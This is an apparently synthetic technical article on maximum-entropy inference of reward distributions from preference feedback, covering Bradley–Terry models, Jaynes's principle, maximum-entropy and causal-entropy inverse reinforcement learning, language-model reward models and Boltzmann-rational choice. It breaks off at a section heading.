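# Maximum-entropy inference of reward distributions from preference feedback

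## Preferences, rewards and Jaynes's principle

Maximum-entropy inference of reward distributions estimates what a person wants from a record of that person's choices. It produces a probability distribution over possible accounts of those wants, spread as evenly as the record permits. The method combines psychologists' and economists' statistical models of how people choose with a general rule that the physicist Edwin T. Jaynes proposed in 1957 for assigning probabilities from partial information. Engineers now face this problem most often when they train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

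A reward function assigns each option, or each course of behaviour, a number for how good it is for the person concerned. Preference feedback is a record of which of several options a person chose or ranked higher. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give a typical item in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Someone asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a short apology with a new date, and the other suggests saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The feedback records only that the first answer won, without a score or a reason.

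Suppose that one person compares three answers, A, B and C, to the same question, and judges each pair ten times on different days:

| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 8 | 2 |
| B against C | 8 | 2 |
| A against C | 6 | 4 |

The person prefers A to B and B to C in most of their answers. But their answers vary, and the majority is narrowest between A and C, where one would expect it to be widest.

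### From rewards to choices

To learn about rewards from such a table one needs a model of how rewards produce choices. The usual one for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of choosing A over B depend only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A over B) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))) = σ(β (r(A) − r(B))), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

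The rationality coefficient β measures how strongly choices depend on reward. At β = 0 both options are equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows the probability of choosing the better one approaches 1. With β = 1, the better option is chosen 73 per cent of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 88 per cent when it is 2. Zeng and colleagues, who fix β at 1, derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each option's reward plus a random error and chooses the option with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), this gives exactly the logistic formula.

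In the model, the reward gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Taken alone, a record of eight wins in ten corresponds to a gap of ln 4, about 1.39. Two such gaps make 2.77, which implies that A should beat C about 94 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 60 per cent. No reward function therefore reproduces all three rows of the table. The rewards that make the whole table most probable put neighbouring answers 0.58 apart, which implies winning rates of 64 per cent for A over B, 64 per cent for B over C and 76 per cent for A over C. Under those rewards, each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual total, 14 for A, 10 for B and 6 for C.

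A single best fit conceals how many other reward functions do almost as well. Bayes' rule keeps them all in play. It starts from a prior probability P(r) for each candidate reward function r and multiplies it by the probability of the record under that candidate:

P(r | record) = P(record | r) P(r) / Σ P(record | r′) P(r′),

where the sum runs over all candidates r′. Take just three candidates, with equal prior probability and β = 1. In the first all answers are equally good, in the second neighbours are half a unit apart in the order A, B, C, and in the third they are a full unit apart. The table's thirty judgements then leave the first candidate with probability 0.07, the second with 0.66 and the third with 0.26. That is a reward distribution, a probability distribution over reward functions that expresses how plausible each one is given the feedback.

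### Why many rewards fit the same feedback

The three candidates fit the judgements to different degrees. Some reward functions differ from each other yet fit equally well, and more judgements on the same pairs would not distinguish them.

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the differences between them, so rewards of 0.58, 0 and −0.58 give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 100.58, 100 and 99.42. The choice of constant is harmless as long as only comparisons matter, and analysts usually fix it by setting one option's reward to zero. Zeng and colleagues likewise note that the likelihood in general has no unique maximum, but that knowing the reward of one reference option makes it unique.

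The scale of the rewards is a harder problem. Rewards appear in the formula only multiplied by β, so gaps of 0.58 with β = 1 and gaps of 5.8 with β = 0.1 predict the same table. The same choices could come from a person who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly or from one who cares little and chooses carefully. This doesn't affect the ranking of A, B and C, but it matters when someone has to weigh this person's gain against a drawback measured in different units or against somebody else's loss.

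Suppose D is a fourth answer that the person never saw. Every value of r(D) gives the table the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the distribution of r(D), given the other three rewards, unchanged from the prior. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem when the feedback consists of demonstrations of a task instead of comparisons. Some of the ambiguity there, such as the scale of the reward, never changes which behaviour is best. Much of it does, though perhaps only in situations that the demonstrations never reached. They add that asking the person for comparisons can avoid this kind of ambiguity, but takes more mental effort from the person. However, comparisons help only with the options they include.

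The prior and the choice model both substantially affect the inferred rewards. Each is a probability distribution that someone has to specify before learning anything from the data.

### Jaynes's principle

Jaynes's proposal was to write down the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what one knows. The measure of spread is Claude Shannon's entropy. For a distribution that gives probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to n possibilities,

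H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when one possibility has probability 1, and it reaches its greatest value, ln n, when all n are equally probable. A companion quantity, relative entropy or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p departs from another distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

D(p‖q) is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. If q is uniform over n outcomes, D(p‖q) equals ln n − H(p), so maximising the entropy of p is the same as minimising D(p‖q).

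The maximum-entropy principle is then: among the distributions that satisfy the known constraints, choose the one with the highest entropy. Typically a constraint fixes an average. Let fᵢ be the value of some quantity in case i, and suppose that its average must be F. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by adding each constraint to the objective with an unknown weight, here α for the requirement that probabilities sum to one and λ for the average:

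L = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − α (Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ (Σ pᵢ fᵢ − F).

At the maximum the derivative with respect to each pᵢ vanishes:

−ln pᵢ − 1 − α + λ fᵢ = 0.

Solving for pᵢ gives an exponential, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one fixes the constant in front:

pᵢ = exp(λ fᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(λ fᵢ).

The constraint determines λ through the equation d(ln Z)/dλ = F. Korbel (2026) points out in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* that entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so this stationary point is the only maximum. If the problem constrains several averages, the exponent becomes a sum with one λ for each. Jaynes (1968) notes in *Prior Probabilities* that, in this general solution, a redundant constraint gets λ = 0 and drops out. He also notes that contradictory constraints leave the equations without a solution, so the method returns nothing rather than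 a misleading result.

Jaynes's best-known illustration comes from lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, and Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* restates it. Someone has tossed a die many times and tells you only that it averaged 4.5 spots, where a fair die would average about 3.5. What probability should you give to each face on the next toss?

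Plenty of distributions have mean 4.5. One of them puts probability one half on 4 and one half on 5, with entropy 0.69. Another puts 0.3 on 1 and 0.7 on 6, with entropy 0.61. Each rules out four faces on no evidence whatever. The maximum-entropy solution has fᵢ = i, so each face is more probable than the one before by the same factor, exp(λ). Setting the mean to 4.5 gives λ = 0.371 and a factor of 1.449, and the probabilities of the faces from 1 to 6 are, to three places,

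0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240, 0.347.

The distribution has an entropy of 1.614, compared with 1.792 for a fair die. The difference of 0.178 is its relative entropy from the uniform distribution. It favours high numbers only as much as the reported average requires, and it gives every face a nonzero probability.

### Grounds for the rule

Jaynes used a counting argument to justify choosing the maximum-entropy distribution over the others with mean 4.5. Of all the sequences of tosses with that average, many more have frequencies near the maximum-entropy values than near any other set, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of tosses. Korbel illustrates this with five dice that total 19. The faces 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 can fall in 120 different orders and the faces 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 in only 5, so the first combination is 24 times as probable. The argument works well for dice, but it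 assumes repeated trials in which every sequence starts out equally likely, and a person's reward function is not the outcome of a repeated trial. Two other justifications are stronger for rewards because they don't require repetition.

John Shore and Rodney Johnson gave the first of them in 1980, as a set of axioms for any procedure that turns constraints into a distribution. The procedure should give a unique answer, and relabelling the possibilities should only relabel the answer. Treating separate subsets of the possibilities one at a time or all together should give the same result, and so should treating separate systems with separate constraints either way. Shore and Johnson concluded that only maximising entropy, or in the general case minimising relative entropy, meets all four demands. Later work has weakened this conclusion. According to Jan Korbel, Jos Uffink showed that the axioms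 as written admit a whole family of measures, built on the sum Σ pᵢ^q, with Shannon's entropy as the case q = 1. Petr Jizba and Korbel reached the same conclusion in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018). With q = 2, the die's probabilities rise in equal steps instead of equal ratios: 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252 and 0.310. A stronger premise singles out Shannon's entropy: one may treat disjoint subsystems as statistically independent. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) finds this premise in the formal step of Shore and Johnson's derivation. Applied to rewards, it means that if one constraint concerns a person's taste in poems and another that person's taste in medical advice, the inferred distribution should contain no correlation between the two. This is a sensible default for someone who knows of no connection, but it is still an assumption about people that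 does not follow from the weaker axioms.

Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid (2004) give a different justification in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, using a game between a forecaster and Nature. The forecaster announces a distribution q, and Nature picks the true distribution from those that satisfy the constraints. The forecaster's loss when case i occurs is −ln qᵢ, so confidence in the wrong case leads to a large loss. The maximum-entropy distribution is the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The proof is short when the constraints are averages, and the die illustrates it. Since the maximum-entropy probabilities are exponential in i, the loss on face i is linear, 3.283 − 0.371 i. Its expected value depends only on the mean of i, so it equals 1.614, the entropy, under every distribution with mean 4.5, and Nature cannot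 make it larger. Any other forecast has an expected loss above 1.614 when the true distribution is the maximum-entropy one, because only forecasting the true distribution minimizes expected loss. The uniform forecast always has a loss of 1.792, and the forecast that allows only 4 and 5 risks an infinite loss.

Grünwald and Dawid credit the result to Flemming Topsøe, who had it by 1979. They neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, but they warn that worst-case reasoning has its own problems and note that the conflict between the principle and Bayesian updating is unresolved. The guarantee is also specific to logarithmic loss, which suits forecasters and designers of codes because their results depend on the logarithm of a probability. Someone who uses a reward distribution to choose an action has a different loss, which is the reward that the action forgoes. Grünwald and Dawid extend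 the theorem to other losses, but each loss has its own version of entropy, and Shannon's is in general no longer the one to maximise. For reward learning, the result is therefore a strong reason to think that the maximum-entropy distribution is a safe description of what the feedback leaves open, but a weaker reason to think that acting on it is safe.

### Continuous rewards and testable information

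The simple definition of entropy is a sum over discrete outcomes, such as the faces of a die, so it does not work for rewards, which are real numbers. If one replaces the sum with an integral, −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx, the result depends on the units and coordinates used for x, and so does the distribution that maximises it. Suppose that β = 1 and one knows only that the gap g between r(A) and r(B) lies between −5 and 5. Maximising the integral over g gives a uniform distribution, under which the probability that the person would choose A more than nine times in ten is 0.28. Working with the choice probability σ(g) instead of g is equally reasonable, but the same method and knowledge then give 0.09.

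Jaynes traced the fault to the formula. Taking the discrete entropy to its limit, as the possibilities crowd ever closer together, yields

H = −∫ p(x) ln(p(x) / m(x)) dx,

where m(x) describes how densely the possibilities lie before any constraint applies. When m is itself a probability distribution, this is minus the relative entropy D(p‖m), and its value does not change with the coordinates. The solution keeps its exponential form with m in front: p(x) is proportional to m(x) exp(λ f(x)). With no constraint at all, p equals m. The function m, the reference distribution, thus plays the part of a prior, and the principle cannot supply it. Jaynes called the lack of a rule for choosing m the shortcoming from which maximum entropy had suffered, and proposed to find m from the symmetries of a problem. For rewards it remains a choice that the analyst has to make and defend.

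The analyst must also supply the constraint, which Jaynes explicitly required to be *testable*. Information about an unknown quantity θ is testable if, for any proposed distribution, a procedure can determine whether the distribution agrees with it. "θ is less than 6" is testable, and so is "there is at least a 90 per cent probability that θ exceeds 10". His counterexample is a report that a certain Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might be greater than 100. The report is relevant if one respects Jones's judgement, but no calculation can determine whether a given distribution is compatible with it.

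Even a testable constraint can be a bad one. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), objects to requiring a distribution's expectation to equal an observed average. He argues that neither logic nor probability theory requires this step, and that it looks natural only because we tend to picture distributions with a single sharp peak, where the average is also a typical value. Some models of random networks have two peaks, with the average in the improbable region between them. The fitted distribution then has the observed value as its average but gives that value a very low probability. Reward distributions can also have this shape, for instance when a person's choices fit either of two very different tastes.

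Jaynes's own example in 1968 had a better-supported constraint. It concerned the position of an impurity atom in a crystal, and the constraint was the average of a quantity measured in many previous instances. He used the resulting maximum-entropy distribution as a prior and showed how Bayes' rule would update it on the results of a further experiment. For rewards, there are no previous measurements to average. The table of A, B and C records choices, and "A beat B eight times in ten" does not meet Jaynes's requirement as a statement about rewards, because we cannot check a proposed distribution over reward functions against it without adding a rule that connects rewards with choices. The statement "r(A) exceeds r(B) by 1 on average over the distribution" can be checked without such a rule, but it is not in the table, so the value of 1 needs a separate justification.

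## Deciding which distribution is to have maximum entropy

Researchers who learn rewards from behaviour have applied Jaynes's principle to four different probability distributions. They call all four approaches "maximum entropy", but the results are not interchangeable.

| What has maximum entropy | What stays fixed | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| A person's choices, given a reward function | The average reward of the chosen options | A rule for how the person chooses |
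| Whole trajectories, such as routes through a city | The average of each feature of the behaviour | Trajectory probabilities and one set of reward weights |
| A table of win probabilities | Each option's expected number of wins | Win probabilities and one reward per option |
| Reward functions | Averages over the rewards, such as the margin of A over B | A reward distribution |

A maximum-entropy win table fitted to the thirty judgements of answers A, B and C gives A a 0.76 chance of winning its next comparison with C. Bayes' rule, applied to the three candidate reward functions considered earlier, gives a probability of 0.93 that r(A) exceeds r(C). If a thousand more judgements followed the same pattern, the 0.76 would stay about the same because it describes how the person behaves, while the 0.93 would approach 1 because it describes what the analyst knows.

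Only maximizing entropy over reward functions leads directly to a reward distribution, which is exponential in form. Maximizing entropy over a person's choices, win tables or trajectories produces a model of behaviour, and getting a reward distribution from that model requires adding a prior and applying Bayes' rule. For choices, the model is the Boltzmann choice rule. Confusion usually starts with win tables and trajectories, because both calculations return rewards as a by-product.

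### Rewards from win totals

Henery (1986) derived the Bradley–Terry model from maximum entropy. Joe (1988) derived it again in *Majorization, Entropy and Paired Comparisons*, apparently unaware of the earlier paper. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) presents this derivation along with about two dozen others.

Suppose that a person compares options i and j on mᵢⱼ occasions. Let pᵢⱼ be the chance that i wins, so that pⱼᵢ = 1 − pᵢⱼ, and let wᵢ be the number of comparisons that i won in all. The constraint is that each option's expected wins equal its actual wins:

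Σⱼ mᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ = wᵢ for every i.

The quantity to maximise is the entropy of all the comparisons together,

S = −Σ mᵢⱼ [pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ + (1 − pᵢⱼ) ln(1 − pᵢⱼ)],

where the sum counts each pair once. Attaching a multiplier λᵢ to each constraint gives

L = S + Σᵢ λᵢ (Σⱼ mᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ − wᵢ).

Raising pᵢⱼ adds to the expected wins of i and takes the same amount from j, so both multipliers appear in the derivative, with opposite signs:

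mᵢⱼ [ln((1 − pᵢⱼ) / pᵢⱼ) + λᵢ − λⱼ] = 0.

Hence ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = λᵢ − λⱼ, or pᵢⱼ = σ(λᵢ − λⱼ). This is the Bradley–Terry model with λᵢ in place of β r(i). Each option has one parameter λᵢ because it has one constraint, not because the problem assumed rewards.

In the running example, the totals of 14, 10 and 6 wins leave only one degree of freedom. If A beats B with probability x, then B must beat C with probability x, and A must beat C with probability 1.4 − x. The entropies below are for one judgement on each pair.

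| A over B, and B over C | A over C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.346 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.711 |
| 0.64 | 0.76 | 1.858 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.833 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.674 |

The bottom row is the observed record. The maximum is at x = 0.64. With B's multiplier set to zero, A's multiplier there is 0.576 and C's is −0.576. The difference between A's and C's multipliers, 1.15, is the rate per win at which the greatest attainable entropy of the thirty judgements starts to fall as expected wins move from C to A.

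Maximum likelihood always gives the same rewards, as it did earlier. Under the Bradley–Terry model the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to λᵢ is wᵢ − Σⱼ mᵢⱼ σ(λᵢ − λⱼ), which is zero exactly when the constraint holds. Joe noted this link too. Anyone who has fitted a Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood has therefore also solved the entropy problem, and the entropy derivation adds no new estimate. It does show the model's assumptions, since the Bradley–Terry model follows if an analyst keeps only the win totals from the record and adds as little as possible.

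It is debatable whether the totals deserve that role. Hamilton and colleagues quote a rhetorical question in favour of the constraint: what could it mean to claim, from the results alone, that a team should have expected to win more games than it did? They find this appealing but note that it doesn't account for the bias in a finite record. If A had won all twenty of its judgements, for example, the constraint would force its win probabilities to 1 and its reward to infinity, which twenty judgements can't justify. The rewards are finite only if, however the options are divided into two groups, some option in each group has beaten one in the other. When this condition holds, the constraint can always be met. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, prove that, for tournaments in which each pair meets once, Bradley–Terry models can approximate any possible list of expected wins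 arbitrarily closely. Duncan Luce, whose axiom of choice leads to the same formula, doubted in 1959 that maximum entropy belonged in the study of choice.

### Cycles disappear

The recorded rates at which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A are each 0.16 higher than the fitted rates. These discrepancies form a cycle in which each option gains in one comparison what it loses in the other, so they do not change the win totals.

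Suppose the judgements form a pure cycle, in which A beats B in eight out of ten, B beats C in eight out of ten, and C beats A in eight out of ten. Each answer wins ten of its twenty judgements, so the maximum-entropy table puts every win probability at one half and every reward at zero, as it would for a person who didn't care which answer they got. But indifference describes this record poorly, because somebody who tossed a coin for each judgement would produce a cycle at least this strong, in either direction, only about once in 3,000 sets of thirty judgements. The fit doesn't reveal this mismatch, because it satisfies all the constraints exactly.

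According to Hamilton and colleagues, Bühlmann and Huber found in 1963 that the converse also holds. If a record contains a win for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A, reversing all three leaves the win totals unchanged. If those totals carry all the information about the rewards, the odds around the loop must multiply to one. Only the Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition, so using it means treating cycles as noise.

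Preference cycles are sometimes noise, but they can also arise when a person judges by tone one day and accuracy another, or when several people's judgements are pooled. For example, three people who rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are each consistent, but in their pooled judgements A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times out of three, and all the fitted rewards are zero. The model has a single reward per option because it constrains each option's total wins. An analyst who wants to keep the cycle can instead constrain the wins within each pair. Maximum entropy then returns the observed table unchanged, with a separate multiplier for each pair, and in general no reward function reproduces that table.

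### Other entropy functions

The logistic curve comes from Shannon's entropy. Suppose that one replaces the entropy of each pair by some other concave function G(p), largest at p = ½ and symmetric about it, and leaves the constraints alone. The condition at the maximum becomes

−G′(pᵢⱼ) = λᵢ − λⱼ,

so each choice of G gives its own curve from reward gaps to win probabilities.

Joe showed that one such choice yields the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the main rival of Bradley–Terry. In this model, the error in each perceived reward is normal instead of Gumbel, and the probability that i beats j is Φ(λᵢ − λⱼ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. It uses the function G(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), the height of the standard normal density at the point with area p to its left. The derivative of G is −Φ⁻¹(p), so the condition becomes Φ⁻¹(pᵢⱼ) = λᵢ − λⱼ. Aldous and Kolesnik use the same method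 to obtain a model with Cauchy errors, which have much heavier tails, from a function equivalent to G(p) = (1/π) ln sin(πp).

All three can be fitted to the totals 14, 10 and 6. In the last column of the table, the reward gap is ten times the fitted gap between neighbouring answers.

| Error in perceived reward | A over B | A over C | Chance of an upset across a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (Bradley–Terry) | 0.640 | 0.760 | 1 in 318 |
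| Normal (Thurstone–Mosteller) | 0.639 | 0.761 | about 1 in 5,200 |
| Cauchy | 0.649 | 0.751 | 1 in 16 |

Hamilton and colleagues report that the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller fits are usually very similar in practice. Here they differ by about a thousandth on the answers the person compared, which is too little for thirty judgements to detect. Far outside the data they differ by a factor of about 16, and the Cauchy model makes an upset about 20 times as likely as the Bradley–Terry model does. So maximum entropy justifies the logistic curve only if the entropy is Shannon's, and the case for Shannon's entropy rests on treating separate judgements as independent unless something links them. Shannon's entropy also has a practical advantage, because matching the win totals and maximising the likelihood give the same rewards with the logistic curve but slightly different ones with the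 normal curve.

### Trajectories

When the feedback is a demonstration, such as a drive across town, each option is a whole course of behaviour, or trajectory, and there are far too many for a win table. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied Jaynes's principle to the distribution over these trajectories. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning.

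They describe each trajectory ζ by a list of feature totals f(ζ), for instance miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum, θ · f(ζ), with unknown weights θ. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had shown in 2004 why the average features matter. Average reward is θ times average features, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's average features earns the same average reward whatever the true weights are. But many distributions over trajectories have the same averages, and many weights explain the same behaviour. Weights of zero make every trajectory optimal. Ziebart and colleagues settle the matter by taking the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy

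Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃,

where f̃ is the demonstrator's average. The solution has the usual exponential form,

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

and the multipliers θ serve as the reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and better ones are exponentially more so.

Suppose a commuter has three routes to work, which take 20, 25 and 30 minutes, and averages 23 minutes over many days. The commuter could get that average by taking the 20-minute route 70 per cent of the time and the 30-minute route otherwise, or by using a mixture of the two quicker routes. The maximum-entropy probabilities are 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154, with a weight of −0.128 per minute.

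As with win tables, fitting the weights by maximum likelihood gives the same result, because the gradient of the average log-likelihood is f̃ minus the average features under the model. The win table is the special case in which the whole record of thirty judgements is one trajectory and its features are the number of wins for each answer. The exponential distribution over records then splits into independent judgements, each following the Bradley–Terry model.

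Maximizing entropy over whole trajectories can give different probabilities from maximizing it at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good roads between two places, two of which share their first stretch. Maximum entropy over trajectories gives each road a probability of one third. A model in which the driver chooses at each junction by the best route available from there gives the separate road one half and the other two one quarter each, only because of where the fork is.

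They tested the method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a map of over 300,000 road segments. The model learned weights for 22 features from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the other 7,403 from their start and end points. Its most probable route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the actual one on average, compared with 77.3 per cent for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4 per cent for always predicting the fastest route. The improvement over the junction-by-junction model is small but statistically significant. Accurate route prediction doesn't establish that the learned weights were the drivers' own, and the model assumed that all the drivers shared a single set.

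### Random environments need causal entropy

The exponential formula is exact only if the same actions always lead to the same result. When transitions are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the exponential by the transition probabilities, which they present as an approximation for cases where randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer give a small example of how it can fail. A traveller can take a long, safe path to a goal with a reward of 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a place with a reward of −100.

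Without discounting of later rewards, the approximate formula gives the safe path a weight of e, the lucky shortcut ½e and the unlucky shortcut ½e⁻¹⁰⁰. After normalisation, the traveller takes the shortcut a third of the time and practically always succeeds. In reality, half of all attempts fail, and the shortcut's average reward is −49.5. If a person avoided the shortcut, an analyst who fitted rewards with this formula would overestimate their aversion to it, because the formula ignores the risk.

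The fault lies in what the entropy counts. The entropy of a trajectory is the sum of two parts, one from the person's actions and one from the chance events that follow them. Maximising the sum favours actions with uncertain results, for no reason to do with the person. *Causal entropy* keeps only the part from the actions, and at each step it conditions only on what the person could know by then:

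H = E[−Σₜ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Maximising causal entropy with the same feature averages fixed leads to a pair of equations that one solves backwards from the end of the task:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

with π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Here r is the immediate reward and s′ the state that follows. Chance now enters through an ordinary average, so the shortcut has value −49.5 against 1 for the safe path, and the probability of taking it is about 10⁻²². In an environment without chance events, causal entropy and the 2008 method agree.

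### One reward function or a distribution over them

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning computes a distribution over trajectories, together with the single weight vector that makes the demonstrations most probable. The causal version also returns one reward function. Gleave and Toyer contrast this with *Bayesian* inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a posterior distribution and so gives some probability to every reward function that fits the demonstrations and that the prior allows. People often mistakenly describe the maximum-entropy method as a way of obtaining a distribution over reward functions, which is understandable because Ziebart and colleagues themselves write of "learning a probability distribution over driver preferences, destinations, and routes".

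For the commuter, an average of 23 minutes gives a maximum-entropy weight of −0.128 per minute, whether the average comes from ten trips or a thousand. But ten trips leave the weight very uncertain. With a flat prior, its posterior standard deviation is about 0.085 after ten trips and 0.0085 after a thousand. Letting the feature averages vary within a margin of error doesn't make the maximum-entropy solution represent this uncertainty. As Ziebart and colleagues explain, it amounts to adding a penalty on large weights and finding the peak of a posterior, which is still a single point.

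There are practical reasons to prefer a single point. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that maximum-entropy methods had learned rewards from pixels and for simulated robots, whereas Bayesian methods had worked only in small problems. The likelihood form also allows a neural network to replace the weighted sum, although Gleave and Toyer point out that matched averages and maximum entropy then no longer justify the result.

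Reward models for language models invite a similar confusion. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, prove that if a person prefers one text to another with odds p\*(x) : p\*(y), for some probability distribution p\* over texts, then the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward satisfies

exp(r(x)) ∝ p\*(x).

Training a reward model is therefore a form of density estimation, which means estimating a probability distribution from samples. In the running example, exponentiating the rewards 0.576, 0 and −0.576 and normalising gives probabilities of 0.53 for answer A, 0.30 for B and 0.17 for C. These probabilities describe how the person divides preference among the answers, but they do not measure how sure anyone should be of the rewards.

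The density reading makes the assumptions about people easier to see. A long text has a lower probability than a short one because it contains more words. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated a judge whose p\* was a language model trained only on long sentences. Under the odds rule, this judge preferred short sentences to long ones 97 per cent of the time. When they divided each log-probability by the length of the sentence, the figure fell to 5 per cent. The same p\* can therefore produce opposite preferences, depending on the rule that turns it into choices.

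In another of their simulations, one judge likes iced coffee and another likes it hot, and the data do not record who made which judgement. A model that assumes a single judge learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither judge wants. A reward distribution would not have prevented this. If every reward function under consideration describes one judge who follows the odds rule, more comparisons only concentrate the posterior further on reward functions that favour lukewarm coffee.

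## Modelling a person who chooses well enough

Before maximising the entropy of a person's choices, an analyst has to decide what those choices achieve on average. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) fixes their average reward, an idea that comes from Herbert Simon. Economists in the 1950s usually assumed an "economic man" with stable preferences and the skill to calculate the best attainable course of action. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon wrote that work on the theory of the firm had raised great doubts about this model. He held that people *satisfice*, taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Jeon and colleagues express "good enough" as the expected shortfall ε, the amount by which the person's average reward falls below that of the best available option.

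### Options and what they stand for

The model needs a list of options, which Jeon and colleagues call the choice set, and a reward for each option. A *grounding function* ψ links each option to the behaviour it stands for, or to a probability distribution over behaviours. When a person compares two answers, the choice set contains those two answers, and each stands for itself. When somebody demonstrates a task to a robot, the choice set contains every trajectory the person could have shown, although nobody lists them.

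Grounding matters more when the feedback is not itself a behaviour. Suppose that somebody switches a robot off when they could have done nothing. Pressing the button stands for the trajectory in which the robot stays where it is, and doing nothing stands for the one it was about to complete. The press is therefore an ordinary comparison between two trajectories, in which the person chose the first. A spoken instruction stands for a random trajectory among those consistent with it, and its choice set contains the other instructions that the person might have given. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with never moving, but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would more likely have asked for that.

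Jeon and colleagues call feedback of this kind a *reward-rational choice*. They also warn that the analyst may misidentify an implicit choice set, since nobody observes it. Such a mistake can also affect ε, because the shortfall depends on the best option in the set. If the best option is worth 1 and the analyst adds another worth 2 that the person never considered, the shortfall of the same behaviour rises by 1.

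### The satisficing problem

Write r(c) for the reward of whatever option c stands for. Jeon and colleagues look for the choice probabilities P(c) that

maximise −Σ P(c) ln P(c), subject to Σ P(c) r(c) = max r − ε.

This is Jaynes's die problem with rewards in place of spots. The solution is again exponential, and the multiplier is now the rationality coefficient:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)).

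The Boltzmann choice rule therefore follows from fixing the average reward alone. As β grows, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the chosen option's reward, which is positive unless all the options are equally good. Each possible ε therefore determines exactly one β, and β falls as ε rises.

If the person chooses among three options with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and the average reward is 0.8, then ε = 0.2. With x = exp(β/2), the probabilities are proportional to x², x and 1, and the constraint becomes 0.2x² − 0.3x − 0.8 = 0. The positive root is x = 2.886, which gives β = 2.12.

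| Person | ε | β | Probabilities of the options worth 1, 0.5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | approaches 0 | approaches +∞ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Careful | 0.05 | 4.75 | 0.91, 0.08, 0.01 |
| Less careful | 0.2 | 2.12 | 0.68, 0.24, 0.08 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Perverse | 0.8 | −2.12 | 0.08, 0.24, 0.68 |
| Anti-rational | approaches 1 | approaches −∞ | 0, 0, 1 |

The paper includes the perfectly rational, random and anti-rational cases, but its formula for the largest possible error has the wrong sign. It uses min r − max r, which gives −1 here and would leave no permissible value of ε. The correct expression is max r − min r, and the theorem is unaffected.

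### From a choice to a reward distribution

With this choice rule, Bayes' rule gives the reward distribution after a single choice:

P(r | c) ∝ P(r) × exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)).

The sum in the denominator runs over the choice set and depends on the reward function, so it does not cancel. A choice therefore supports reward functions that put the chosen option above its alternatives, not simply those that give it a high reward. If pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function, their probabilities multiply. Jeon and colleagues let each type of feedback have its own β. As β grows without limit, Bayes' rule eliminates every reward function that rates some alternative above the chosen option.

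Suppose a person picks X from the options X, Y and Z, and the analyst considers three reward functions with equal prior probability. The functions assign X a reward of 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively, and each assigns the other two of these values to Y and Z. With β = 2.12, the probability of choosing X is 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08 respectively. Because the priors are equal and these numbers add up to 1, they are also the posterior probabilities of the three functions.

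### A threshold is not an average

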